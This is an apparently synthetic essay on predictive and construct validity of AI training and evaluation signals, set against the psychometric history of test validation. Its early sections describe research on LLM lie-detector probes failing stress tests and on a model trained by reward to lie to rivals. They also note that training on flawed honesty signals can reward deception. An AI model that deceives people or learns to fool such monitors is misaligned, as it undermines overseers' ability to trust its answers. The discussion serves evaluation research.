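# Predictive usefulness and construct validity in the signals used to train and evaluate AI

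## Signals, outcomes and what a score is said to mean

People who build, buy and regulate AI systems judge them largely by numbers. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. Developers also track how well a model predicts text, how much human raters like its answers and, more recently, what goes on inside the model while it answers. A signal is a number computed from a model's outputs, internals or training run and used to judge or train the model. Some signals correlate with good outcomes even though nobody can say what they measure, or experts disagree about it. Psychologists have worked with tests like that for roughly a century, and machine learning now has many of them too. How far anyone should trust such a signal depends on what it is used for.

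Lie detectors for language models illustrate the difficulty. They read a model's internal state as it answers and return a score for how truthful the answer is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors from earlier research. In the ordinary test, a model answered factual questions either as a plain assistant or in the role of someone like a flat-earther, and most of the detectors separated true answers from false ones well. In a more unusual test, the instructions called for a single number in square brackets, and the question was "What is 7+6?" The detectors scored two candidate answers: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, and "[11]", which keeps the format but is wrong. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier detectors tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful.

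The ordinary results gave little sign of this, because true answers usually share other properties. In the ordinary data, the honest answer was also the more probable wording in 83.1% of pairs on average. Honest answers also tend to comply with what developers have trained the model to do. A detector that responded only to probable wording, or only to obedience, could therefore pass many tests of truthfulness. Such properties are confounders, meaning that they correlate with the attribute of interest in the data and could produce the same scores.

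Suppose a team has built such a detector and has only the ordinary results. The detector correctly flags false answers, but the team can't tell whether it is responding to falsehood, unlikely wording or disobeyed instructions. The team must decide which uses of the detector these results justify. It could put a warning beside doubtful answers, choose whichever of two models gets better readings, train a model until its readings improve, or tell the public that a model is honest.

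### How developers train a language model, and what a probe reads

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. Pretraining rewards predicting the text well, whether or not the text is true, so a pretrained model can continue the writing of a climate scientist or a conspiracy theorist.

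Afterwards, developers train the model to behave as a helpful assistant, largely through reward. The model produces answers, some procedure scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human or expert judgments. Its score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

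The reward can also be a simple table. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. A true answer to an ally earns +1 and a false one −1. With a rival, a false answer earns +1.5 and a true one −2. If allies and rivals are equally common, a model that always answers truthfully averages −0.5 per answer, one that always answers falsely averages +0.25, and one that answers falsely only to rivals averages +1.25. After training on this table, Google's Gemma-2-9B answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation and truthfully on nearly every ally trial. Other models trained the same way did not reach this level, so a reward table does not guarantee the behaviour that would earn the most.

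As a model processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers don't come with labels, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. A probe usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the logistic function to convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. For example, if two activations are 3 and −1 and their weights are 1 and 2, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the score is about 0.73. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations. To make a truth probe, researchers collect activations for statements known to be true or false, and an algorithm finds weights that give the true statements high scores and the false ones low scores.

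The algorithm has only those labels to learn from. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are the same on every ally trial. If one researcher trains a probe for "truth" on ally trials and another trains one for "the prescribed answer", the two probes will have identical weights and will differ only in name, because each researcher named the probe after what they had in mind.

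### Forecasting an outcome and measuring an attribute

Anyone who relies on a score is claiming that it forecasts an outcome, that it measures an attribute nobody can observe directly, or, often, both. Checking the first claim requires a criterion, which is a recorded outcome to compare with the forecasts, such as whether fact-checkers later found the answer false or how many customers complained. Predictive validity is the degree to which the score forecasts the criterion, whatever the score measures. The second claim is about attributes such as honesty or reasoning ability, which psychologists call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct.

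*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that the model will also do well on the linear algebra questions in a textbook, or that it can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert. The textbook claim is easy to check by giving the model the questions. The claim about reasoning covers much more than the contest measures, and no single set of questions would settle it.

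A score can predict an outcome even when nobody knows what the score measures. Suppose a company gives candidate chatbots a quiz of crossword clues and finds, year after year, that the bots with high scores go on to resolve more customer requests. The company doesn't know what the quiz scores reflect, but it could be vocabulary, the amount of text in pretraining, or skill with terse instructions.

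A test can also measure what it is said to measure and still fail to predict the outcome. The same company might test how accurately each bot multiplies large numbers without help. The test clearly measures that skill, but in service every bot uses a calculator for arithmetic, and the scores are unrelated to how many requests each bot resolves.

Similar conflicts can arise with real benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines whether benchmarks that imitate paid professional work capture anything beyond general test-taking. A test of how the scores vary together and a test of how well they predict one another give conflicting results for the same benchmarks.

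### Reading a correlation and an AUROC

Two statistics come up constantly in arguments about prediction. A correlation describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no straight-line relation. Take four chatbots with quiz scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80 that resolve 20, 40, 30 and 50 requests an hour. The average score is 65 and the average number of requests is 35. For each bot, multiply its distance from one average by its distance from the other:

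(−15 × −15) + (−5 × 5) + (5 × −5) + (15 × 15) = 400

The correlation is this sum divided by the largest value it could have reached given the spread of the two lists. Here that largest value is 500, so the correlation is 0.8. This is a high correlation, but it comes from only four bots. If the four request counts had been assigned to them at random, the correlation would still be 0.8 or higher one time in six.

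AUROC suits outcomes with two possible values, such as true or false. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three true answers truthfulness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives two false answers 0.6 and 0.3. The true answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value of 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards, so reversing it would make it perfect. In von Klinski and colleagues' ordinary test on Llama, most of the earlier detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.94. In the bracket test, nearly all of them fell below 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

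A detector with a high AUROC can still give mostly mistaken warnings when false answers are rare. Suppose the team sets its detector to catch 90% of false answers, and at that setting it also flags 5% of true ones. If only 10 of 1,000 answers are false, users will see 9 correct warnings and about 50 mistaken ones.

### Four uses of a signal

Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues in *Valid for What?* that different purposes require different properties of a measuring instrument, so even its validity can depend on its purpose. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high can show which of two rooms is warmer, but it is no good for deciding whether the pipes will freeze. Signals about AI systems have four common uses, each with its own requirements.

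Forecasting uses the signal to predict what will happen, without changing the model. The team would be forecasting if it put warnings beside answers that fact-checkers are likely to find false. This requires the relation between signal and criterion to hold in new cases of the kind being forecast. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that a check of this relation must count the right units. If the claim is about future models, a thousand questions put to each of four models still count as four cases. Forecasting does not require an interpretation of the signal. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method for predicting a new model's missing benchmark scores from the scores already known. The method essentially summarizes each model in two numbers and each benchmark in two more, chosen to fit the known scores, and nobody has to say what those numbers represent.

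Selecting means choosing among finished models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that benchmarks help determine which improvements to a model count as useful, so selection happens throughout development as well as at purchase. The signal has to rank the candidates actually on offer correctly. In the chatbot example, the overall correlation was 0.8, but a buyer choosing between the two middle bots by quiz score would have taken the one that scored 70 and got 30 requests an hour instead of 40. If a signal overestimates or underestimates every bot's output by the same amount, it can still be used for selection because the order is unchanged, but its forecasts will be wrong.

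When developers train on a signal, they use it as a reward and change the model to raise it. The relation between signal and outcome must then hold for the behaviour that training produces, which may look nothing like the behaviour in the data where the relation was first observed. If the team's detector actually responds to obedience, rewarding truthful readings could mean rewarding a model for writing "[11]". Salaudeen and colleagues warn that further training on a measure that misses the intended capability may become teaching to the test. To find out whether this has happened, developers need other evidence that was not used in training, such as a held-out signal, which they set aside to check the result.

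The fourth use is to claim that the model has a property, such as honesty, the ability to reason or safety. This claim depends on what the score means. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a well-known definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The team would have to show that its readings change with falsehood even when likely wording and obedience would predict the opposite, and say what it means by a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a plain assistant with no incentive to deceive. Under that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says that the Earth is flat, though many people would call that acting.

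Claims about what a score measures often have little evidence behind them. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. A single label can also cover several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HarmBench, a safety benchmark whose total score people read as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and finds that several underlying dimensions predict models' responses far better than one does. Some properties have no agreed outcome to check against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests of properties such as situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances, and omits comparison with an established standard because none exists.

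## What psychologists require before a test score is given a meaning

A company might find a crossword quiz score useful for predicting which chatbots will resolve the most customer requests, without knowing what the score measures. For a long time, most psychologists would have accepted this. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) describes the period from 1920 to 1950, when testers judged a test by its correlation with a criterion. The success of the Army Alpha, a mental test for American recruits in the First World War, had helped turn them towards practical prediction. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates".

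This view has clear advantages. Anyone can recompute a correlation, and people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree that a test identifies good clerks. But a correlation can hold for a reason that won't last. Shepard repeats an example in which arm length predicted how fast people packed goods on an assembly line, because the examinees happened to sit far enough from the materials that long arms helped. An employer who knew only the correlation would keep hiring people with long arms even after the seating changed and long arms no longer helped.

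### Operationism

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave psychologists a more principled reason to stop at what they could observe. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, summarizes Bridgman's operationism as the view that a concept means the same as the operations by which people measure it. "Intelligence" then means only the procedure that yields a score on a particular IQ test. Psychologists can then avoid arguing over what intelligence is, which they have never settled. Borsboom mentions a study that asked a number of theorists to define it and got a slightly different answer from each. Operationism also keeps psychologists from claiming more for a score by giving it an impressive name.

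Several testing specialists of the 1950s held similar views. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, quote Harold Bechtoldt, who said that checking a test against a criterion means accepting a set of operations as an adequate definition of the thing measured. Anne Anastasi wrote that to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion "is pure speculation". Spiker and McCandless proposed replacing validation with a list of how strongly each test predicts other observed variables. On Borsboom's reading, Bechtoldt discussed construct validity in 1959 without assuming that constructs refer to anything real.

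The doctrine causes difficulty when there are two ways to measure something. Bridgman accepted that two sets of operations strictly give two concepts, each of which should have its own name. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists instead speak of "temperature" for both the sun and a gas in a room. No single procedure measures both, but physicists' theory treats them as the same quantity. Spiker and McCandless tried to reduce the difficulty by applying an old test's predictive record to a new test that predicts the old one well. Cronbach and Meehl answer that this is safe only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any reliable variation of its own.

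### Why Cronbach and Meehl added construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association, which included Cronbach and Meehl, tried to decide what a publisher should investigate before selling a test. It distinguished four kinds of validity. For predictive validity, testers record the criterion some time after the test. For concurrent validity, they record it at about the same time, for instance to find out whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation. Content validity requires the questions to be a fair sample of a defined body of material. The committee introduced construct validity for tests that had neither a satisfactory criterion nor an agreed body of material to sample.

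Many personality tests had no criterion that was clearly better than the test itself. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a drawing while copying it are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity. But the psychiatrist has called one easygoing patient rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. It is then arbitrary to call one measure the test and the other the criterion, and looking for a better criterion raises the same question again.

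Cronbach and Meehl show what construct validation adds with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist who uses X only to predict sweating needs to report nothing beyond this correlation, the students and the conditions. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Ambitious students would also sweat at the news, but perhaps not at a threat to their finances, and their scores should be related to their career aims. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other groups, all of which fits anxiety. X has almost no relation to career aims or social class, which counts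 against ambition.

The argument depends on a theory of what anxiety does. For Cronbach and Meehl, making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws can connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with each other. They call the system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Part of a network might state that threats make anxious people sweat, that anxiety makes people reason worse under stress, and that anxious people score high on X. Together these imply a testable prediction that high scorers on X should reason worse when given electric shocks, and in the example they do, with a correlation of 0.55. A network must include some observable quantities, and the researcher must state the steps leading to them openly enough for others to reject them. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness"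 only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the first that a test does not measure aggressiveness and the second that it does.

Giving a test score a meaning takes a lot of work, but it allows predictions about criteria nobody has tried. Test X can forecast sweaty palms without any construct. A counsellor, though, has to predict how a client will behave in many situations, some of them unique, for which no correlation with X exists. The counsellor can use what psychologists have learned about anxiety, much as clinicians could guess how new groups would score on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. An operationist might use past correlations to predict similar criteria instead, but somebody would still have to decide which criteria are similar. Cronbach and Meehl note that even a summary of what a group of indicators has in common contains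 guesses. I find their argument more convincing, though the counsellor's forecasts are only as good as the theory of anxiety behind them.

When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be flawed. A researcher can always defend a favourite test by blaming the theory. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to take that risk in their own work, provided they go on to collect fresh data with a better theory. They tell users to stop using the test when the evidence is negative.

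Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could express construct validity, but thought that data could sometimes set bounds. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a creative laboratory task, a tentative estimate is that creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Few psychologists have calculated even these rough bounds for their tests, and Schimmack concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

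### Reading a multitrait-multimethod table

A high correlation between two tests of anxiety might arise only because both are questionnaires and some people tick "yes" to everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of an attribute and a method of measuring it. To separate their effects, a researcher has to measure at least two attributes with at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

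Suppose the company believes that its quiz measures vocabulary, and wants to distinguish vocabulary from skill at following instructions. It measures both attributes in many chatbots, using two methods for each: crossword-style clues and staff ratings of long conversations. Suppose also that the variation in each score has four independent sources. Something common to all four measures contributes 20%, the attribute the measure is named for contributes 25%, the method contributes 45%, and random error contributes 10%. The correlation between two measures is then the sum of the shares they have in common.

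| | Vocabulary, clues | Instructions, clues | Vocabulary, ratings | Instructions, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, clues | (0.90) | | | |
| Instructions, clues | 0.65 | (0.90) | | |
| Vocabulary, ratings | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Instructions, ratings | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. Convergent evidence comes from measuring one attribute in two ways. The clues and the ratings for vocabulary both reflect the common source and the attribute, so they correlate 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. On its own, this correlation would look like decent support for the company's belief.

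Discriminant evidence requires comparing the correlation between the two vocabulary measures, 0.45, with the other correlations in the table. It should be higher than the correlation between measures that differ in both attribute and method, and it is, since that correlation is 0.20. Ideally, it should also be higher than the correlation between measures of different attributes that use the same method, but it is much lower, since vocabulary and instruction-following correlate 0.65 when clues measure both. A chatbot's vocabulary score on the clues therefore depends more on how well it handles clues than on its vocabulary.

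Campbell and Fiske detect a method effect by comparing the correlation between two attributes measured by the same method with their correlation when measured by different methods. In the company's table, the difference is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, which is exactly the share that came from the method. Real data never match this exactly, and unequal reliabilities can distort the comparison. With three or more attributes, they also check whether the pattern of correlations among the attributes is the same under every method.

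The remaining 0.20 is harder to interpret. It could reflect a general ability or something the two methods share, such as their reliance on English. Campbell and Fiske faced the same problem with tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, where Philip Vernon had attributed 61% of the systematic variation to a general factor. That factor might have been workshop experience or practice with multiple-choice answer sheets. They thought nobody could interpret it without using more varied methods and measuring more varied attributes. The broad factors researchers find in AI benchmark scores raise the same problem.

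Most of the real tables Campbell and Fiske collected looked worse than the invented one. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Hunger and thirst in rats correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of the same drive. Three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, which gave no reason to regard social intelligence as a separate ability. Even among trainee clinical psychologists, whose data were among the best, self-rated assertiveness correlated 0.46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness and 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. Campbell and Fiske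 used the tables they happened to know of and admitted that these included few of the classic successes of testing. The results therefore don't reliably show how often tests fail, but they do give good reason to distrust a convergent correlation reported by itself.

Agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show minimal convergence. Researchers can never fully establish discrimination, because they can show that a measure differs from the alternatives in the table but not from every other attribute. The bracket test of lie detectors added obedience to a format as an alternative, and most of the detectors failed.

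Campbell and Fiske considered their approach compatible with operationism. They kept its demand for concrete procedures but asked for several procedures per concept, which they called convergent operationalism. Researchers still use the design. Marsh et al., in work accepted in October 2025, extend it with latent correlations, which estimate how the underlying attributes are related once measurement error is removed.

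### Messick and Kane on interpretation and use

By the 1990s testers usually spoke of three kinds of validity, having merged the predictive and concurrent kinds. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), objected that people treated them as substitutes for one another. He considered validity an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores. That judgment depends on coverage of the material, the mental processes of the test takers, the scoring rule, generalization to other tasks and groups, correlations with other measures, and the consequences of testing. A correlation with a criterion also contributes, but it should make sense given what the test and the criterion measure.

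Messick says a score can go wrong because the test leaves out important parts of the construct or because it picks up things that don't belong to it. A history exam with difficult reading passages does the second, since poor readers who know their history will get low marks. Messick grants that the reading load is relevant to the criterion and causes no problem if the only purpose is to forecast success in a job that requires both reading and history. It becomes a fault when somebody interprets the marks as knowledge of history, even though the same variation in scores can help the forecast.

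Messick's inclusion of consequences is the most disputed part of his account. In his view, a harmful result does not by itself make a test invalid. Students from one school may do badly because the school taught them little, in which case the scores may be accurate and the harm is a matter for social policy. But if they do badly because of irrelevant reading passages, the harm is evidence of a defect in the test. Some measurement specialists complained that values and social effects overburdened the concept of validity. Messick replied that values had always been part of score interpretation and that it was better to discuss them openly.

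Michael Kane proposed in 1992 that testers first lay out the argument from a score to a particular interpretation and use, then check its assumptions. Kane's example, as Messick describes it, is a placement test that sends students either to calculus or to remedial algebra. Kane examined seven assumptions behind this policy. The policy makes little sense unless calculus requires the algebra on the test and the remedial course teaches that algebra. A correlation between test scores and calculus grades would not show whether the remedial course teaches it.

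Messick thought Kane's approach helpful but risky, because the argument may have gaps. For example, Kane's analysis never examined the use of a total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Shepard prefers Kane's approach, mostly for practical reasons. Messick's full treatment of validity runs to about 100 dense pages and describes a process that never ends, which in effect lets testers stop early. Shepard wants them to ask what a testing practice is claimed to do and gather the evidence for that claim.

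Some schools use readiness tests to decide which children should wait a year before kindergarten. Such a test might predict school performance quite well, but schools that use it this way also assume that waiting helps low scorers. According to Shepard, the existing comparisons found that the extra year brought no academic benefit and some emotional harm. Test users had ignored these findings because they considered them research on school programmes rather than on the validity of the test.

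### Borsboom on what makes a test valid

Borsboom and colleagues define a test as valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores, so they think most of this literature is about the wrong thing. Borsboom's dissertation distinguishes validity, which a test has or lacks, from validation, the research people do to find out whether a test is valid. Predictive correlations and expert reviews of the questions are ways to investigate validity, and he thinks psychologists were wrong to treat each method as a kind of validity.

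He also argues that a network of laws can't supply the meaning Cronbach and Meehl wanted from it. Suppose a theory holds that intelligence goes with more general knowledge and less crime, and that an IQ test correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. These correlations fit the theory, but many other attributes would produce them too, and psychology has no theories precise enough to exclude them all. He concludes that a psychologist who says the test measures intelligence must be referring to something real that affects the scores, and that researchers should study how the attribute produces the answers instead of collecting more correlations.

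*The End of Construct Validity* argues against defining validity by the strength of evidence. In the 17th century, chemists interpreted some measurements as readings of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. If validity depends on the evidence available at the time, those interpretations were valid and later became invalid. Under the same definition, even the claim that a test measures nothing could have high construct validity if the evidence for it were good.

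A defender of Messick can accept both results, because Messick called validity an evolving property and a well-supported belief can turn out to be false. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes Borsboom's validity as a property of instruments and Messick's as a property of inferences, which suggests that they disagree partly about what the word "validity" means. In practice, Borsboom's definition directs researchers to investigate causes, about which a pattern of correlations can mislead. It is less useful to someone who has to act on incomplete evidence, and Borsboom acknowledges that its central claim is hard to prove or refute. Taken literally, it is also lenient. In the company's table, vocabulary causes a quarter of the variation in the clue scores, so the clues would count as a valid test of vocabulary even though the method has a larger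 effect.

### The crossword quiz under each account

Under any of these accounts, the company would need more than evidence that the quiz predicts resolved requests to justify advertising its chatbots' "superior language ability." The accounts differ on whether the quiz is valid and on what the company should find out before it uses the scores to decide which chatbots to buy.

Guilford would call the quiz valid for predicting resolved requests and ask nothing further. If the scores also correlated with the chatbots' prices, the quiz would, by his standard, be valid for predicting those too. A strict operationist would report the same correlation but call the result a crossword score and not name it after anything broader. On that view, an edition with new clues would be a different measure, and the company would have to check its predictions again.

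Cronbach and Meehl would agree that the quiz has predictive validity, but would say that the question of construct validity hasn't come up, because nobody has yet proposed an interpretation of the scores. That question comes up when the company opens a telephone line and has no record of how quiz scores relate to spoken calls. The quiz's forecasts may well carry over to calls if it reflects vocabulary, but probably won't if it reflects skill with terse written instructions. Campbell and Fiske's table would help the company work out which it reflects.

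Messick held that every use of a test involves some interpretation, so even if the company stayed with written requests, he would ask why the quiz predicts and what follows from relying on it. Perhaps the clues favour chatbots that are good with polished English, and customers who write in broken English get worse service as a result. That harm would count against the quiz because it would come from leaving out a skill the job requires.

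Kane's approach allows the company to make a modest claim, for instance that higher-scoring chatbots of the kinds already tested will resolve more written requests. The company would have to show that new chatbots resemble the old ones and that "resolved" means the customer's problem is really solved, but it would not have to name a construct. Shepard favours this approach but would still press for an explanation, which the employer with the long-armed packers lacked. She holds that test users are increasingly obliged to explain why a test predicts and why anyone should rely on the relationship.

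Borsboom would reply that the company hasn't said what the quiz is supposed to measure, so it can't yet ask whether the quiz is valid. If chatbots differ in vocabulary and those differences affect their scores, the quiz is valid for vocabulary, whether or not the company knows it and even if vocabulary makes no difference to customer service. To test whether vocabulary affects scores, the company could train copies of one chatbot on rare words, change as little else as possible, and see whether their quiz scores rise.

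## Selection tests that predict job performance without an agreed meaning

In the late 1930s the psychologist Starke Hathaway and the psychiatrist J. C. McKinley began building a questionnaire at the University of Minnesota as a quick aid to psychiatric diagnosis. In the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, people answered "true" or "false" to about 550 statements about themselves. Hathaway and McKinley chose the statements for depression much as Guilford's remark about correlations would suggest. They gave the statements to patients diagnosed with depression and to people who were not patients, many of them visitors to the university's hospitals, and kept those that the two groups answered differently. They didn't decide in advance which answers were signs of depression.

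Psychologists call this method empirical keying. Suppose 70% of depressed patients and 50% of visitors answer "false" to some statement. A "false" answer then adds a point to the depression score, whatever the statement is about. On the real depression scale, answering "false" to "I sometimes tease animals" adds a point, and nobody has to explain why. The scales do need to be checked on new people, because more than 25 of 550 statements would separate the two groups by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Hathaway and McKinley tested their scales on new patients for this reason.

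Critics of questionnaires complained that people misread the questions, don't know themselves well, or lie. Paul Meehl, who later wrote with Cronbach about construct validity, replied in a 1945 article, *The Dynamics of "Structured" Personality Tests*. The complaints are serious if the tester treats each answer as an accurate report, but Meehl treated it as a piece of behaviour. If hypochondriacs say more often than other people that they have many headaches, saying so is a useful sign of hypochondria, whether or not their heads hurt more. Meehl argued that testers should use data to find out what each answer correlates with outside the test.

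This is a good defence of using the scales to make the diagnoses they were based on, but clinicians soon wanted to do more. One scale came from patients whom psychiatrists had diagnosed as psychopathic. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl listed other groups who scored high on it, including Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors called them unafraid of mental patients. No sensible criterion covers all of these people. The original scoring key contained no theory of the personality behind the scores, but clinicians who knew the scale well had formed a rough one, so they could still predict that the hunters and actors would score high.

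Users also had trouble telling one disorder from another. Patients with almost any diagnosis are unhappier than hospital visitors, so scales built by comparing the two groups measured general distress as well as whatever was specific to the diagnosis, and they correlated highly with one another. When Auke Tellegen and colleagues published restructured scales in 2003, they first measured this shared distress, which they called demoralization, and then looked for what was distinctive about each scale. They could hardly have done that without some view of what the scores meant. Meehl had changed his mind by 1972 and wanted theory to guide every stage of building a personality test.

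### How well assessment centres predict

Employers, too, have relied on tests mainly for their predictive record. Psychologists have argued for decades about one such test, the assessment centre, where a small group of candidates works through exercises that imitate a manager's job. Candidates might deal with a pile of letters and memos (an in-basket exercise) or have to reach a decision together with nobody in charge (a leaderless group discussion). Trained assessors note what each candidate does, sort their notes under dimensions such as leadership or planning, and rate the candidate on each dimension. They then usually discuss the candidate until they agree on one overall rating.

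The assessment center method grew out of selection work in the Second World War, and AT&T brought it into industry in 1956. Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues (1987) reported in *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* that more than 2,000 organizations were using it. They collected 107 correlations between candidates' overall ratings and various outcomes, drawn from 50 studies. The raw correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.78, and the average after statistical corrections was 0.37.

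The average depends on the outcome. Russell and Kuhnert (1992), in *New Frontiers in Management Selection Systems*, report averages of 0.36 for ratings of job performance, 0.36 for career progress, 0.35 for performance in training, and 0.53 for ratings of a manager's potential.

The corrections make a large difference to such figures. The standard correction for error in the outcome measure divides the observed correlation by the square root of that measure's reliability. Gaugler and colleagues took the average reliability of supervisors' ratings to be 0.61, which has a square root of about 0.78, so an observed correlation of 0.28 would become 0.36. Another correction allows for range restriction, which arises because employers see the later performance only of people they hired. If a test correlates 0.40 with performance among all applicants and the employer hires only the top 10% of scorers,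 the correlation among those hired will be about 0.18.

Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. Many studies had tested existing employees who had not been hired using the test in question, so there was little restriction to correct. Their revised validity estimate for assessment centres is 0.29. They cut the estimate for tests of general mental ability by much more, from 0.51 to 0.31. The newer figures are probably more accurate, but assessment centres predict job performance moderately well on either set.

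A particular centre may predict much better or worse than average. Gaugler and colleagues estimated that the corrected correlations still had a variance of 0.017, or a standard deviation of 0.13. If the correlations follow a bell curve around 0.37, nine in ten are between about 0.16 and 0.58. Centres predicted better when they used more kinds of exercise, when candidates also evaluated one another, and when the assessors were psychologists rather than managers. An employer opening a new centre can therefore expect it to have some predictive value, based on other employers' results and without any theory of what it measures. The employer needs more specific evidence to estimate how well it will predict.

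### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth to an employer

A correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained, since its square is only 0.16. It can still be worth a lot to an employer with many applicants to choose from. To calculate the gain, express each applicant's score and later performance as distances from the applicants' average, in standard deviations. (In a bell-shaped, or normal, distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) If score and performance are jointly normal with correlation r, applicants with a score of x will on average perform at r times x. The average performance of the people hired is then r times their average score:

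average gain in performance = r × φ(c) / p

Here p is the share of applicants hired, c is the cutoff score for hiring, and φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at that score. For the top 10%, c is 1.28 and φ(c) is 0.1755, so the average score of those hired is 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755. With a correlation of 0.4, their average performance is 0.4 × 1.755 = 0.70 standard deviations above the applicants' average.

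| Share of applicants hired | Average score of those hired | Gain if r = 0.29 | Gain if r = 0.37 | Gain if r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

A gain of 0.70 puts the average new employee ahead of about 76% of the applicants, but the test is still a poor guide to any one person. Under the same assumptions, about 23% of those hired would do worse than the average applicant.

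The calculation doesn't depend on why r is 0.4, so it works just as well for a test that nobody understands. It does assume that average performance rises in a straight line with score, right up to the highest scores, that r is the correlation among applicants, and that new applicants resemble those in the study. It also assumes that the employer hires strictly by score and that the people who get offers accept them. A small pool lowers the gain. The best of ten applicants is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from hiring that person is 0.62 standard deviations of performance. All these figures use random hiring as the baseline, and an employer who already interviews well would gain less by adding the test.

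Above all, the calculation assumes that candidates don't change in response to the test. Suppose coaching for in-basket exercises raises some candidates' scores without making them better managers. If coaching adds as much variation to the scores as there was before, and this variation is unrelated to performance, the correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.28 and the gain from 0.70 to 0.50. Coaching that taught people to manage better might not reduce either figure. An employer who knows only the old correlation can't tell which kind of coaching candidates are getting until new hires have been at work for some time.

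### Ratings that follow the exercise

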